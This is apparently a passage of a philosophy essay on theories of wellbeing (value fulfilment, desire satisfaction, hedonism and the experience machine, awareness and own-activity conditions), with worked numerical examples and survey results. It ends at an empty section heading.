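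Fulfilling a value means meeting the standards that come with it. Someone who values friendship accepts standards for how to treat a friend, and can fall short of them while believing they meet them. Some standards require achievements, and others require having the right attitudes or being a certain kind of person. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius says that these standards vary from person to person and can change over time. Two people may both value music, but one can't feel successful without performing, while the other only wants to listen well.

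Meeting the standards isn't enough if the person has stopped caring about them. Suppose a lawyer works towards a partnership for fifteen years and gets it a year after losing interest in the law. She has met the standards of her old value, but on Tiberius's theory she hasn't fulfilled a value, because fulfilment includes still thinking that the standards matter to how one's life goes. Desire theorists who count only present desires would also deny that the partnership benefits her. But Tiberius makes valuing itself part of doing well, so people need their values to be fairly stable. She allows that values can be too stable, and thinks the right amount of stability is a difficult practical question.

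The relations between values also matter. People value some things mainly as means, as a runner may value marathons for the sake of fitness, and others as ways of valuing something more general, as a pianist values playing as a way of valuing music. Values can also conflict. Tiberius's example is Bob, who cares most about meaningful work and his family and never has enough time for both. He may still do better by keeping both than by giving one up. Suppose each has a weight of 10 and he currently achieves 60 per cent of what he hopes for in each, for a total of 6 + 6 = 12. If he left his family and succeeded perfectly at work, he would have only 10. He probably wouldn't succeed perfectly, because working all the time brings diminishing returns, and his health and enjoyment would suffer without close relationships. If leaving his family raised his success at work only to 70 per cent, he would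 have 7.

These numbers are only an illustration. Tiberius thinks that value fulfilment comes in units too large for anyone to rank possible lives by small gains and losses. Partly for that reason, and partly because a person can organise the same values successfully in different ways, she denies that each person has a single best life. Her model of a good life for a person is a set of lives that are roughly equally "value full". The set changes as people make choices. A young woman may be able to live equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but after twenty years of practising law she can't expect as much from medical school as she could have at the start. People who have children come to value them so much that almost all of their best lives from then on are ones in which the children are healthy and happy, though many of these people could have had value full lives if they had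 never had children.

Like Brandt and Railton, Tiberius relies on an ideal, but hers is an ideal life rather than an ideal person. Her theory therefore avoids the objections to a fully informed self. But it is still hard to find out which values a person could hold and live by, and Tiberius admits that her theory makes this harder in some ways.

### Criticising values from within

Because the standard is a whole life, a value theorist can argue from a person's own concerns that some of their values are bad for them. Someone obsessed with money may be neglecting other things they value, or may fail to value their health, which they need for almost everything else. Tiberius imagines Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels, but has no talent for it. These are fine things to value, but Jane needs another way to realise them, perhaps in a different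 art.

Anorexia nervosa is a harder case. A person with anorexia may want above all to be thin and may organise her life around it. Tiberius replies that thinness competes with the person's other values, including physical and mental health, and with life itself, without which she can't fulfil any value. A desire theorist can also point out that starving frustrates many other desires, but still counts the wish to be thin at full strength before subtracting the damage, whereas Tiberius can deny that thinness is an appropriate value for this person at all. Tiberius allows that success at an inappropriate value isn't always entirely bad, because it usually brings pleasure or a sense of accomplishment, which people also value.

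The argument is strongest when the person still cares about her health. If she has stopped caring about it and would accept an early death, Tiberius can still object that dying early leaves little time to fulfil any value, including thinness. This is true, but it makes anorexia sound bad only because it shortens the time she has to fulfil her values.

A conflict between values doesn't show which of them should give way. Tiberius discusses Joe, a gay evangelical Christian who deeply values his church, though it completely rejects his sexual identity. If Joe also values romantic relationships, he can't fulfil all his values. Tiberius says that as Joe's friend she would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church. But he may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or he may not care very much about romance. She counts it in her theory's favour that it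 explains why it is so hard to know what would be best for Joe. That seems fair, though anyone who thinks the church is the problem in Joe's life can't reach that conclusion from his values alone.

Whether life goes well for the man who counts blades of grass depends on what else he cares about and how he feels about counting. If he wants company and never has any because he is always in the park, counting displaces something he cares about. If he finds it tedious but feels driven to do it, it doesn't suit his emotions. But if he loves it, endorses it on reflection and cares about nothing that it displaces, Tiberius concedes that his life could go well for him. She more or less has to, because she thinks something can be good for a person only if that person can see it as good. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to believe that such a life could go well, even if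 the man values nothing else.

The concession costs less than it may seem to. Tiberius points out that almost everyone values health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work, and a life of counting grass would be a poor one for anyone who does. So in practice she and an objective-list theorist disagree only about very unusual people. (A manager could, of course, make someone very unusual.)

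### Raibley's scores and why he gave them up

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes a version of the value theory that lends itself to scoring. When someone knowingly realises one of their current values through their own activity, this is good for them in proportion to how important the value is to them at the time. When they fail to realise one, it is bad for them in the same way. So the wellbeing in a stretch of life is roughly

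W = (m₁ + m₂ + …) − (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where each m is the importance of a value in an episode of realising it, and each n is the importance of a value in an episode of failing. The sum is only rough, because many defenders of the theory also count pain and anxiety as directly bad.

A value-fulfilment theory adds up wellbeing much as a desire theory does, but it counts fewer things. It excludes cravings and whims. It also excludes the recovery of Parfit's stranger on the train, because it requires people to take an active part in realising their values (the own-activity condition). Raibley also thinks that people will struggle to find a shortcut to wellbeing on this theory, since changing what they care about is harder than acquiring easily satisfied desires.

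But he then argues that the sum leaves too much out. A man at a market sees some nice-looking apples, wants one, buys it and eats it. Apples aren't among his values, so eating one adds nothing to the sum, yet it seems to have done him a little good.

An example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly poses a more serious problem. Christine Korsgaard had described someone who wants a piece of cake, steps back from the desire, decides that the cake isn't worth the fat and calories, and walks away from the fridge with a sense of dignity. Arpaly observed that this could be the inner monologue of a woman with severe anorexia who weighs less than eighty-five pounds. She experiences herself as choosing between her desires on their merits. If she also identifies stably with her wish to be thin and treats it as justifying what she does, she meets Raibley's definition of valuing. On his scoring, each refused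 meal then benefits her directly, though the illness as a whole is very bad for her.

Heathwood accepted a split verdict like this about the walker's drink from the polluted river, but Raibley won't accept it about anorexia. He thinks that even at the time it would be better for the woman to lose her desire than to satisfy it. He also can't rely on reflection to remove the desire. As he notes, quoting Hilary Kornblith's remark that "there is no second-order magic," people can make the same mistakes in approving of a desire as in forming it.

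Raibley also discusses Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who cares more about wealth and status than about happiness. She has plenty of both, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter and would find the work worthwhile, but she wouldn't accept an average income and social standing for any amount of happiness. The sum makes her life look very good. Raibley denies that she is doing especially well, though he doesn't claim that she is doing badly overall.

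These cases lead him to ask why a theory of wellbeing should give values a special place at all. He answers that values make people effective agents. People form values in response to a great deal of information and can use them in planning. Because people's feelings usually support their values, they can sustain long and difficult projects. So people's success at their values is usually good evidence that they are functioning well as agents, but it can mislead when their values clash with feelings and drives that they can't change.

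Raibley therefore replaces the sum with a comparison. He holds that people are doing well to the degree that they resemble a model agent who functions very well. The model agent realises a wide range of values and is reliably disposed to go on realising them, which takes physical and psychological health, fitting emotions and traits such as good judgement. This agent can pursue all of those values together and revises them in response to experience, such as finding that something brings only misery. The agent's values also conflict as little as possible with the agent's drives and feelings.

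If values count rather than desires, anorexia harms the woman directly, because it destroys the health she needs to realise her other values and puts her values in conflict with her hunger. Claudia falls short of the model because she hasn't let her unhappiness change her goals. The man who bought the apple gains a little, because buying it was a small successful action that didn't interfere with anything he values.

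Raibley doesn't entirely avoid the split verdict, though. He says he isn't content to call such successes beneficial when they occur and bad only overall. But he also allows that realising a self-destructive value can be directly good, as an episode of success, and directly bad in other respects. This is an improvement, because the harm now comes with each refused meal instead of later, but refusing the meal still seems to do the woman some good.

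Judging wellbeing by resemblance to a model doesn't show how to trade one thing against another, whereas adding and subtracting importance does. It also implies that two people with the same successes may differ in wellbeing, because one would have kept succeeding if circumstances had changed and the other was merely lucky. Raibley defends this by pointing out that people seldom know which of several likely situations will come about, so our concept of wellbeing may take all of them into account. This is a good reason to want security, but a weaker reason to think that a lucky life in which nothing went wrong was worse for the person who lived it.

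Raibley's model also makes health and happiness directly good for people who may not care about either. This exposes it to his own objection to objective lists, that some items might not engage the person at all, contrary to Railton's requirement. He replies that even if people must find wellbeing as a whole attractive, they needn't find each ingredient attractive. An objective-list theorist could say the same, but would find it harder to explain why the ingredients belong together. Raibley can explain that people need them to succeed at whatever they care about.

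Raibley and Tiberius now defend a shared view in *Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’*, they propose that the most basic building block of wellbeing is having personal values and realising them through one's own agency. On their view, having values is directly good for people when their motivations, judgements and feelings are aligned. Realising those values over time takes a network of traits and skills, along with good relationships.

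Raibley argues against older theories with the example of someone who could spend money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday. He says that if hedonism or the preference-satisfaction theory were true, all three could be equally good for the person, but that even existing measures of wellbeing show otherwise. A hedonist can accept this evidence, since casinos may give people less pleasure in the long run.

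Tiberius's *Books & Papers* also summarises a psychological version of the theory, from a 2022 article she wrote with Colin DeYoung. The article combines value fulfilment with a theory of personality that treats people as goal-seeking organisms. They define wellbeing as the effective pursuit of values that don't conflict with each other and that suit the person emotionally, motivationally and cognitively. Their theory differs from other psychological theories mainly in not listing intrinsic goods, since each person may have their own.

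### The ascetic

Tiberius and Raibley both want people's values to fit their feelings, but it isn't obvious why the fit matters. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests this with the example of a strong-willed ascetic, who judges that self-denial is the right way to live and suppresses the desires and feelings that conflict with it. If conflict is bad only because it gets in the way of success, the ascetic is doing well, because he doesn't let it get in the way. The reviewer suspects that many people will find this jarring. Tiberius writes that people can learn from their feelings what they care about, which suggests that the ascetic may not value self-denial as fully as he thinks. But the reviewer argues that if feelings are the basis of values, emotional fulfilment seems to be what matters, and fulfilling a value matters only if the value expresses or fits the person's emotional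 nature.

Raibley takes a clearer position in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, where he holds that a conflict between someone's values and feelings they can't easily change is directly harmful, however well the person manages it. He applies this to Lynn, another of Arpaly's examples, who discovers that she is a lesbian, is horrified, and avoids all sexual contact with women. Raibley concludes that Lynn would do better to change her values, and few readers will disagree. It is less clear that a monk who has fasted for thirty years should do the same. If he has come to love the struggle, his feelings partly support his values, and a value theorist can say that he is doing fairly well, but if he has hated every day of it, his case looks much more like Lynn's.

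### The person who values nothing

Severe depression can leave a person finding no value in anything. With nothing to add up, the sum is zero, which would put the person exactly halfway between doing well and doing badly. Tiberius says that this person's life is going badly. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees but doubts that Tiberius's theory supports this conclusion, because someone who really cares about nothing doesn't care about that either. The reviewer suggests that the life may be bad for this person because people have an emotional need to care about something.

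Many depressed people are in a different position. A father may feel nothing when his daughter comes into the room and still judge that she matters more than anything. On Tiberius's account, he still partly values her and is doing badly because he is failing at something he values. The difficulty remains for someone who has lost the judgement and motivation as well as the feeling.

Raibley's comparison gives a better result for that person than the sum does, because someone without values is very far from the model agent. The 2026 chapter also supports this result, since a person who values nothing lacks something that Raibley and Tiberius now regard as directly good. Tiberius had brought valuing capacities into her theory in *Well-being, value fulfillment, and valuing capacities: Toward a more subjective hybrid* (2023). If the capacity to value is itself part of wellbeing, losing it harms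 the depressed person, whatever they now think about it. This seems right, but a strict subjectivist can't accept it, because it makes at least one thing good for people regardless of their attitudes.

### Dahlia gives everything up

A theory of wellbeing should allow that people can sacrifice their own good for something else. Tiberius's example is Dahlia, who gives all her time and resources to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she values. She seems to be sacrificing her wellbeing to a moral cause. But if the cause is what she values most, she can seem to be doing what is best for herself.

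Tiberius answers that Dahlia gives up value fulfilment over her whole life for what she values most at the moment. Suppose we score her values in the style of Raibley, giving the cause 10, her marriage 7 and her music 5. If she succeeds with the cause and loses the rest, she scores 10 − 7 − 5 = −2. If she fails the cause and keeps the rest, she scores 7 + 5 − 10 = 2. She does better overall in the second case, even though the cause is her most important value.

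The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Tiberius's theory would make Dahlia's self-sacrifice irrational, which self-sacrifice isn't supposed to be. The reviewer argues that if her best interest is whatever her values together support, then acting against it means failing to take some of those values properly into account. But this assumes that a rational person always gives every value, present and future, the weight it has in her wellbeing. Tiberius can deny this, because what Dahlia has reason to do may depend on what she cares about now, while how well her life goes depends on what she will care about over the years and how much of it she realises.

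Raibley uses much the same distinction, which he takes from Heathwood, to defend value theories. He imagines a political dissident who values democratic reform above everything and joins a protest, knowing that the state will execute her for it. She gets what she most wants but loses all the values she would have realised in a life of normal length, so the protest isn't the best thing for her.

The case is harder if Dahlia could not live with herself after doing anything less. She would then be worse off keeping her marriage and her music, because she would no longer get much from either. Raibley considers a similar case, in which a dissident expects prison rather than execution if she protests, and will care about hardly anything if she doesn't. He first suggests that her protest may not be a self-sacrifice, and that it would be no less admirable for that. He then suggests that someone can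 make a sacrifice even while choosing what is best for them overall, if they give up things as important as health and happiness. Dahlia still loses her marriage, just as a patient who agrees to an amputation to save their life still loses a leg.

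## What if an outside agent only makes values seem fulfilled?

On the simple desire theory, a manager that deceives Mara about her book and her garden does not improve her wellbeing. Defenders of desire theories usually see this as a strength of their view, and often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which philosophers long treated as a decisive objection to hedonism. But some philosophers think the machine is an equally serious problem for desire theories.

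### The machine and the case against hedonism

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next experiences from a large library, but in the tank she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of her life.

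Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

Nozick's 1989 discussion adds a deception that an ordinary manager could arrange without technology, given enough accomplices. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and his life feels wonderful. Nozick thinks few of us would wish such a life on our children. The man is happy because he thinks he is loved, but he wants to actually be loved.

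Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states the objection to hedonism in three steps:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

Some hedonists deny that their theory recommends the machine. Fred Feldman proposed that a pleasure is worth more when the person takes it in something true, which would lower the value of most pleasures in the machine. His proposal works, but it gives up the idea that only how a life feels matters. Others suggest that the machine would have to erase the person's memory of plugging in, and that she wouldn't survive the change. Bramble answers that if someone else plugs her in while she sleeps, there is no memory to erase, and being in the machine still doesn't seem best for her.

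Desire theorists appear to have an easier time with this case. Fletcher's *Desire fulfilment theory* gives their standard explanation, that wellbeing depends on the world being the way people want it. For Mara the machine is worse than the manager's lies about the book and the garden, because it also takes away her friend. She would still want all three things but have none, so she would score −8 − 6 − 2 = −16 while believing she had them all. Value theorists reach a similar verdict, since a value has standards of success and Mara doesn't meet the standards of friendship by seeming to have a friend.

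Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that this does not support desire theories. The thought experiment treats what people would choose as a guide to what is good for them, and Baber thinks only someone who already accepts a desire theory should allow that. Bramble replies that Nozick's question about choosing only prompts a judgement about what would be best. Nozick's text supports Bramble's reading. Nozick denied that the machine's defect is its failure to give us what we desire. He held that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If he is right, the machine counts against desire theories as well.

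### People who want only the experience

Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for desire theories. They raise two objections. One closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism, and it can take the same three-step form if we choose the right person:

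1. Plugging in would not be best for someone who wants only experiences.
2. If the desire theory is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. So the desire theory is false.

Suppose Tomas wants to feel befriended (strength 8), to feel that he has finished a book (6), and to have the sights and smells of a garden (2). He doesn't care whether there is any friend, book or garden. The machine gives him everything he wants, so he scores 16, as Mara does when the manager really supplies her book and garden. It doesn't deceive him about anything he cares about. Yet Bramble finds that when people say they would happily plug in, others usually think they are making a mistake, rather than concluding that the machine would be best for them.

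A desire theorist could try idealising Tomas's desires. That would help if he misunderstood the machine, but he may know exactly what it is. Even with full information, he might not start to care about real friends, just as Rawls's grass-counter might not get bored.

Another reply is that hardly anyone is like Tomas. Nozick noticed that we often want the experience of doing something only because we first want to do it. Someone who longs to feel loved usually longs to be loved, and would be horrified to learn that the affection was staged. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone who says they would plug in wants only experiences. But it doesn't answer the objection to the theory, because a theory of what wellbeing consists in has to cover unusual people too.

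The desire theorist can also accept that the machine is best for Tomas and say, as Heathwood did about the grass-counter, that his life lacks something other than wellbeing. A hedonist can give the same reply about everyone, which supports Lowe and Stenberg's claim that if either theory fails, both do. But the desire theorist's position seems much easier to believe. A hedonist has to say that the machine would be best even for Mara, who wants a real friend more than anything, while a desire theorist has to say so only about people who don't care whether their friends are real.

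Value theories have the same problem in a milder form. If Tomas values only certain experiences, endorses this on reflection and feels no conflict about it, Tiberius has little basis for calling his values inappropriate. She can again reply, though, that such people are very rare.

Lowe and Stenberg's other objection concerns someone who accepts the desire theory. One way to develop it begins with Nozick's explanation of why people want contact with reality:

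1. Many people want contact with reality because they think it is good for them whether or not they want it.
2. People who come to accept the desire theory can no longer think this.
3. If they lose the desire along with the belief, the desire theory implies that contact with reality no longer benefits them, and the machine may then be best for them.
4. But accepting a theory of wellbeing doesn't make the machine best for anyone.

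Defenders of the desire theory should question the third step of this argument, which seems to show that their theory is false. If the desire disappears, the theory gives a person no reason to want it back. But people can keep wanting something after they stop believing that it is good independently of their wanting it. Someone may love her home town without thinking that it is better than other towns, and a desire theorist may love her husband and want him to be real in the same way. So the objection applies only to people whose desire depended on the belief. For them it is quite strong, and a desire theorist would again have to say that the machine harms them less than it harms everyone else.

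### Having to know about it

On the simple theory, fake successes don't add to Mara's wellbeing, but real successes she never hears about do. If the manager secretly plants the garden and tells her that the ground is bare, she gains as much as if she were sitting in it. Heathwood's variant has the opposite fault, because it counts only believed satisfaction, so she would gain from a fake garden that she thought was real.

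Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, tries to avoid both results. He holds that a person benefits from a satisfied desire at a given time only if, at that time, they want something to be true, it is true, and they are aware of both facts. He uses "aware" to mean consciously knowing, so nobody can be aware of something that isn't true.

The table below compares the theories as applied to Mara. Benefits are weighted by the strength of her desires and added up. The last column subtracts nothing for frustrated desires because Forrester's conditions concern only benefits.

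| What happens | Simple theory | Believed satisfaction | Benefits on Forrester's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara gets the book and the garden, and knows it | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| She gets both but believes she has neither | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| She gets neither but believes she has both | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| She is in the experience machine | −16 | 16 | 0 |

With a secret benefit, as with a convincing fake, Mara gains only from the friendship she really has and knows about. Forrester defends this with two extreme cases. In one, all of a person's desires are satisfied, but he believes that none are and is miserable every day. In the other, which resembles the machine, none of a person's desires are satisfied, but he believes that they all are. Forrester thinks neither person is well off.

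Forrester's main objection to the belief-only theory is that it recommends self-deception. If believing that a desire is satisfied is easier than satisfying it, acquiring the belief is the quicker way to become better off. A manager guided by the theory would fake the book whenever that was easier than writing it. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being".

Forrester also thinks true belief isn't enough. Suppose the manager plants a garden and separately hypnotises Mara into believing she has one. Her belief is true, but she would hold it even if there were no garden, so she doesn't know she has one. On Forrester's theory, she therefore doesn't benefit from it. This seems a little harsh if she is happy about the garden and it exists. Forrester answers that such a belief is too unreliable to secure her wellbeing, although he admits he can defend this only by analogy.

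The awareness requirement handles several older problems well. Parfit gains nothing from the recovery of the stranger on the train unless he hears about it. The woman whose friends hide her institution's collapse stops benefiting from the institution on the day it collapses, because from then on she can't be aware that it is standing. Forrester's hardest case is an author under a repressive regime who wants above all to see his manuscript published. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it is very well received, but the news never reaches him. Forrester thinks the author doesn't benefit. He grants that intuition alone can't settle this, and many readers will probably feel that the author's life went better because of the manuscript's success.

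A rival explanation is that people usually want to know whether they have got what they want. On that view, the author gets one thing he wants and misses another. Forrester imagines two duplicates of Parfit in different universes, each wanting the number of atoms to be prime (with strength 10) and wanting to know whether it is (with strength 1). Neither can find out. If the number is prime only in the first universe, the first duplicate scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the second scores −10 − 1 = −11. It is hard to believe that the first is doing so much better. Forrester adds that a dog may want its owner home without having any concept of knowledge. If the owner is hiding in the bathroom, the dog seems no better off until it finds out.

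Both examples support an awareness requirement, but Forrester's version, which requires conscious awareness at the time of the benefit, may be too strict. Read literally, it implies that Mara gets nothing from her friendship while she is asleep or absorbed in a difficult chapter. He could count her standing knowledge that she has a friend as awareness, but that knowledge isn't conscious at those times, and he requires consciousness partly to explain why beings with no experiences can't be well off.

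### If experience is all that matters

Forrester holds that the facts matter as well as the person's awareness of them, because the value belongs to the combination of desire, fact and awareness, and none of the three is good for the person on its own. He also thinks that pleasure consists in being aware that one has what one wants, so on his theory every benefit comes with pleasure.

The philosopher Richard Kraut draws the opposite conclusion. He used to defend an Aristotelian view on which people do well by developing and exercising their powers of thought, feeling and agency. But in *The Quality of Life* (2018) he holds that only conscious experience is good for people in itself, and that an illusory experience is no worse for them in itself. Theunissen (2023) points out in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* that, on this view, whether your friends actually care about you makes no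 difference to how well your life is going unless it affects your experience.

Kraut still thinks activity matters, and he uses this to answer Nozick. He considers a person listening to a concert inside the machine. If she doesn't think about the music or respond to it, the experience isn't much like a real concert. If a technician writes her responses for her, her own thoughts will seem to come from someone else. Kraut also thinks she can't merely seem to have thoughts about the music, because seeming to have a thought is having one. So she must be active in the machine if it is to match real life.

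This is a strong reply to the picture of the person in the tank as a blob, but it also complicates the value theorist's verdict. Someone who values thinking hard about mathematics could partly fulfil that value by doing so in the machine, and someone who values patience might be patient with people who don't exist. How much a person loses in the machine therefore depends on the standards for fulfilling that person's values.

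Theunissen argues that Kraut closes only part of the gap between doing something and seeming to do it. A listener can feel that she is following a complex piece of music when she is lost. If Kraut counts her experience as equal to that of someone who understands the piece, he can't answer the objection that it matters whether an activity succeeds. If he says the two experiences differ, the machine can't simply supply the better one, because the listener has to achieve the understanding herself and may fail.

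The gap is wider when an activity has a product. Theunissen discusses two novelists who compose the same great novel, one in the real world and one in the machine, where the novel exists only in the writer's mind. Kraut thinks the two are doing equally well, and that it makes no difference to the real novelist whether anybody reads the book. Theunissen disagrees, because a novel is for readers, and someone might still read a real manuscript neglected in a library.

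That shows the real novel has a value the imagined one lacks, but not that its author is better off. If she values writing for readers, a value theorist can explain why she is better off with the real novel, since in the tank she fails by her own standard because there is nothing for them to read. If she only wanted to think a story through to its end, she has succeeded in the tank. Kraut's view is least convincing about love, where a real person's response is usually part of what someone values. If Mara's friend secretly can't stand her, Kraut can say that we wish her a sincere friend for reasons other than her wellbeing, but most of us would be sorry for her sake.

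### What people choose

The argument against hedonism relies on people's reactions to the machine, and since 2010 researchers have asked whether those reactions can be trusted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to marketing and philosophy students, and 84 per cent were against plugging in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent preferred reality. The usual explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself, but they may refuse simply because they don't want to give up the life they already have.

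Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the part of the question quoted in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), the operators apologise for having connected the wrong person and offer a choice between going back to real life and staying, with no memory of the conversation. If people simply preferred reality, most should have asked to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when told nothing about their real life, 50 per cent when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13 per cent when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison.

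| Researchers | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in, on Nozick's 1974 wording | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in, on a shorter wording | 71% |
| De Brigard | Leave for an undescribed real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave for luxury in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave for prison | 13% |
| Weijers | Choose for a stranger who has spent half her life in the machine | 45% |

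The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13 per cent, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. The prison result is also the least useful, because Nozick wasn't asking whether the machine is better than a dreadful life. The Monaco result is more useful, since half of that group turned down a real and luxurious life. But with 24 students in a group, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

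De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they have been living, real or not. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing one's relationships and starting again among strangers. His own experiments suggest this made the preference for the status quo look larger than it is. Refusing to abandon the people and projects you have cared about for twenty years also isn't obviously irrational, even after you learn they aren't what you thought.

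Weijers tried to reduce the effect of people's preference for the status quo by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her time in the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. 55 per cent chose the machine for her. Support for reality was about 40 points lower than with Nozick's original wording. Weijers also tested versions in between, and found that cutting distracting details from the story accounted for 16 points of the drop, choosing for a stranger for 12, and evening out the status quo for 12. So a preference for the status quo explains some of the resistance to the machine but probably not most of it, and close to half of the participants still chose reality for the stranger.

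People also have trouble accepting the terms of the story. Weijers judged that 34 per cent of those who refused the machine had ignored something Nozick stipulated, for instance by worrying that it might break down. Guido Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople, so philosophical training doesn't seem to help. Weijers also discounted participants who found the machine scary or unnatural. A reasonable objection in the encyclopedia is that an artificial life is part of what Nozick was complaining about.

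Hindriks and Douven then replaced the machine with a pill, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the increase may come from pills being familiar, but the pill also makes people feel better without giving them false perceptions of the world. They keep their friends and their work, and lose only feelings that fit their circumstances. We would expect this result if people mind being cut off from reality more than they mind artificial pleasure.

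In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because users of Second Life know they are in a virtual world and spend their time there with other real people.

All these experiments ask what people would choose, but Bramble replies that Nozick's argument needs only the judgement that life in the machine isn't best for someone. A bias could distort that judgement too, but Bramble asks how. It isn't clear why clinging to one's present life would make someone think that contact with reality is good for everyone else. Bramble himself finds the judgement compelling, although he doubts that he desires reality for its own sake.

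Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid the choice by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same throughout, only one of which is real. When Richard Rowland (2017) asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90 per cent picked the one in touch with reality. But he didn't let participants answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Choosing the real life also means giving up no pleasure, so anyone who suspects even slightly that reality matters will pick it. And as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out, the person living the real life also does some good in the world, which may lead people to rank it higher for moral reasons.

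## Does it matter who does the fulfilling?

A manager can write Mara's book, plant her garden, tell her exactly what it did and leave the rest of her life alone. On the simple desire theory, she then scores 16, the highest score her desires allow, because she wanted the book finished and didn't mind who finished it. Many people will still feel that someone who receives everything ready-made is missing something. One explanation is that people often want to do things themselves, and nobody else can fulfil that desire for them. Another is the own-activity condition, under which a value benefits a person only when they take an active part in realising it.

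### Wanting to do it yourself

*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest. An honest manager could fly them to the summit by helicopter, and they would know how they got there, but they wouldn't have climbed the mountain.

The simple theory can account for this kind of loss. Suppose Ines has a friendship like Mara's (8), but wants to write a book herself (6) and grow a garden herself (2). If the manager gives her a finished book and garden, her score stays at 8 − 6 − 2 = 0. The manager may even have harmed her, because if she wanted to write the first history of her village, she no longer can.

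A lot of what people care about is like this. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon, 1996) gives the examples of being a good son and an honourable person. Living up to such an ideal requires responding properly to the reasons it involves, as well as achieving certain results. Nobody can be a good son on someone else's behalf. A manager can't earn a friend's trust for Ines either, though it might introduce her to someone likely to trust her.

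This explanation requires no new theory of wellbeing, and it makes what a delivery leaves out depend on each person's own concerns. But people are often vague about what they want. A woman who says she wants a garden may not know whether she wants to have one or to grow one until she comes home and finds it planted. If she wants only to have one, as Mara does, then nothing is missing on this explanation.

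### Theories that require activity

Raibley instead makes activity part of the theory, and he and Tiberius keep that requirement in their 2026 chapter. He told the University of Kansas that a seminar on Aristotle got him thinking about wellbeing, and that Aristotle's view of wellbeing as an activity rather than a state stuck with him.

To show how the condition works, Raibley describes an American who wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop. It stops, and he knows it has, but he never did anything about it. Raibley says the man gains nothing. A concern that never guides what someone does isn't one of their values in the relevant sense, and the man played no part in the result anyway. If he had raised money for charities that helped to stop the clear-cutting, he would have benefited to some degree. He has to make some causal contribution, but he doesn't have to be solely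 responsible.

Theories of aim achievement have a similar requirement. Keller (2004) distinguishes several views of how achieving a goal benefits someone. On the instrumental view, it does so only if the thing achieved would have been good for the person anyway, so a hedonist would approve of the goal of living happily but not that of eating gravel. On the restricted view, achievement is good for a person in itself, but only if the goal is of the right sort or the person formed it in the right way. Keller puts no such restriction on goals, so achieving even the goal of eating gravel would benefit the person who had it.

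Scanlon holds that success in one's rational aims is one of the things that make a life better, where an aim is rational if nothing about it gives the person good reason to revise or abandon it. He thinks this improves on appealing to idealised desires, such as those a person would have with full information. If full information would make someone want to learn French, learning it is worthwhile because of the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French, and the hypothetical desire adds nothing. Actually having the aim does add something, because nobody can pursue everything worthwhile and choosing what to pursue is a central part of life.

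Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, explains what separates these views from desire theories. He imagines starting a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions. He has what he was striving for, but as a windfall rather than an achievement. Even a desire theorist who counts only desires that people intend to act on would count the inheritance. An aim theorist doesn't count it as a success, because Portmore's efforts didn't bring it about. He can still benefit from the money in all the usual ways.

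The two explanations agree about Ines but disagree about Mara. The table assumes that both women take an active part in their friendships, and that a result delivered to someone who wanted only the result is neither a success nor a failure.

| After the manager delivers the book and the garden | Mara, who wants the results | Ines, who wants to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Simple desire theory | 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 | 8 − 6 − 2 = 0 |
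| Value theory with the own-activity condition | 8 | 8 − 6 − 2 = 0 |

### Someone who wants only the result

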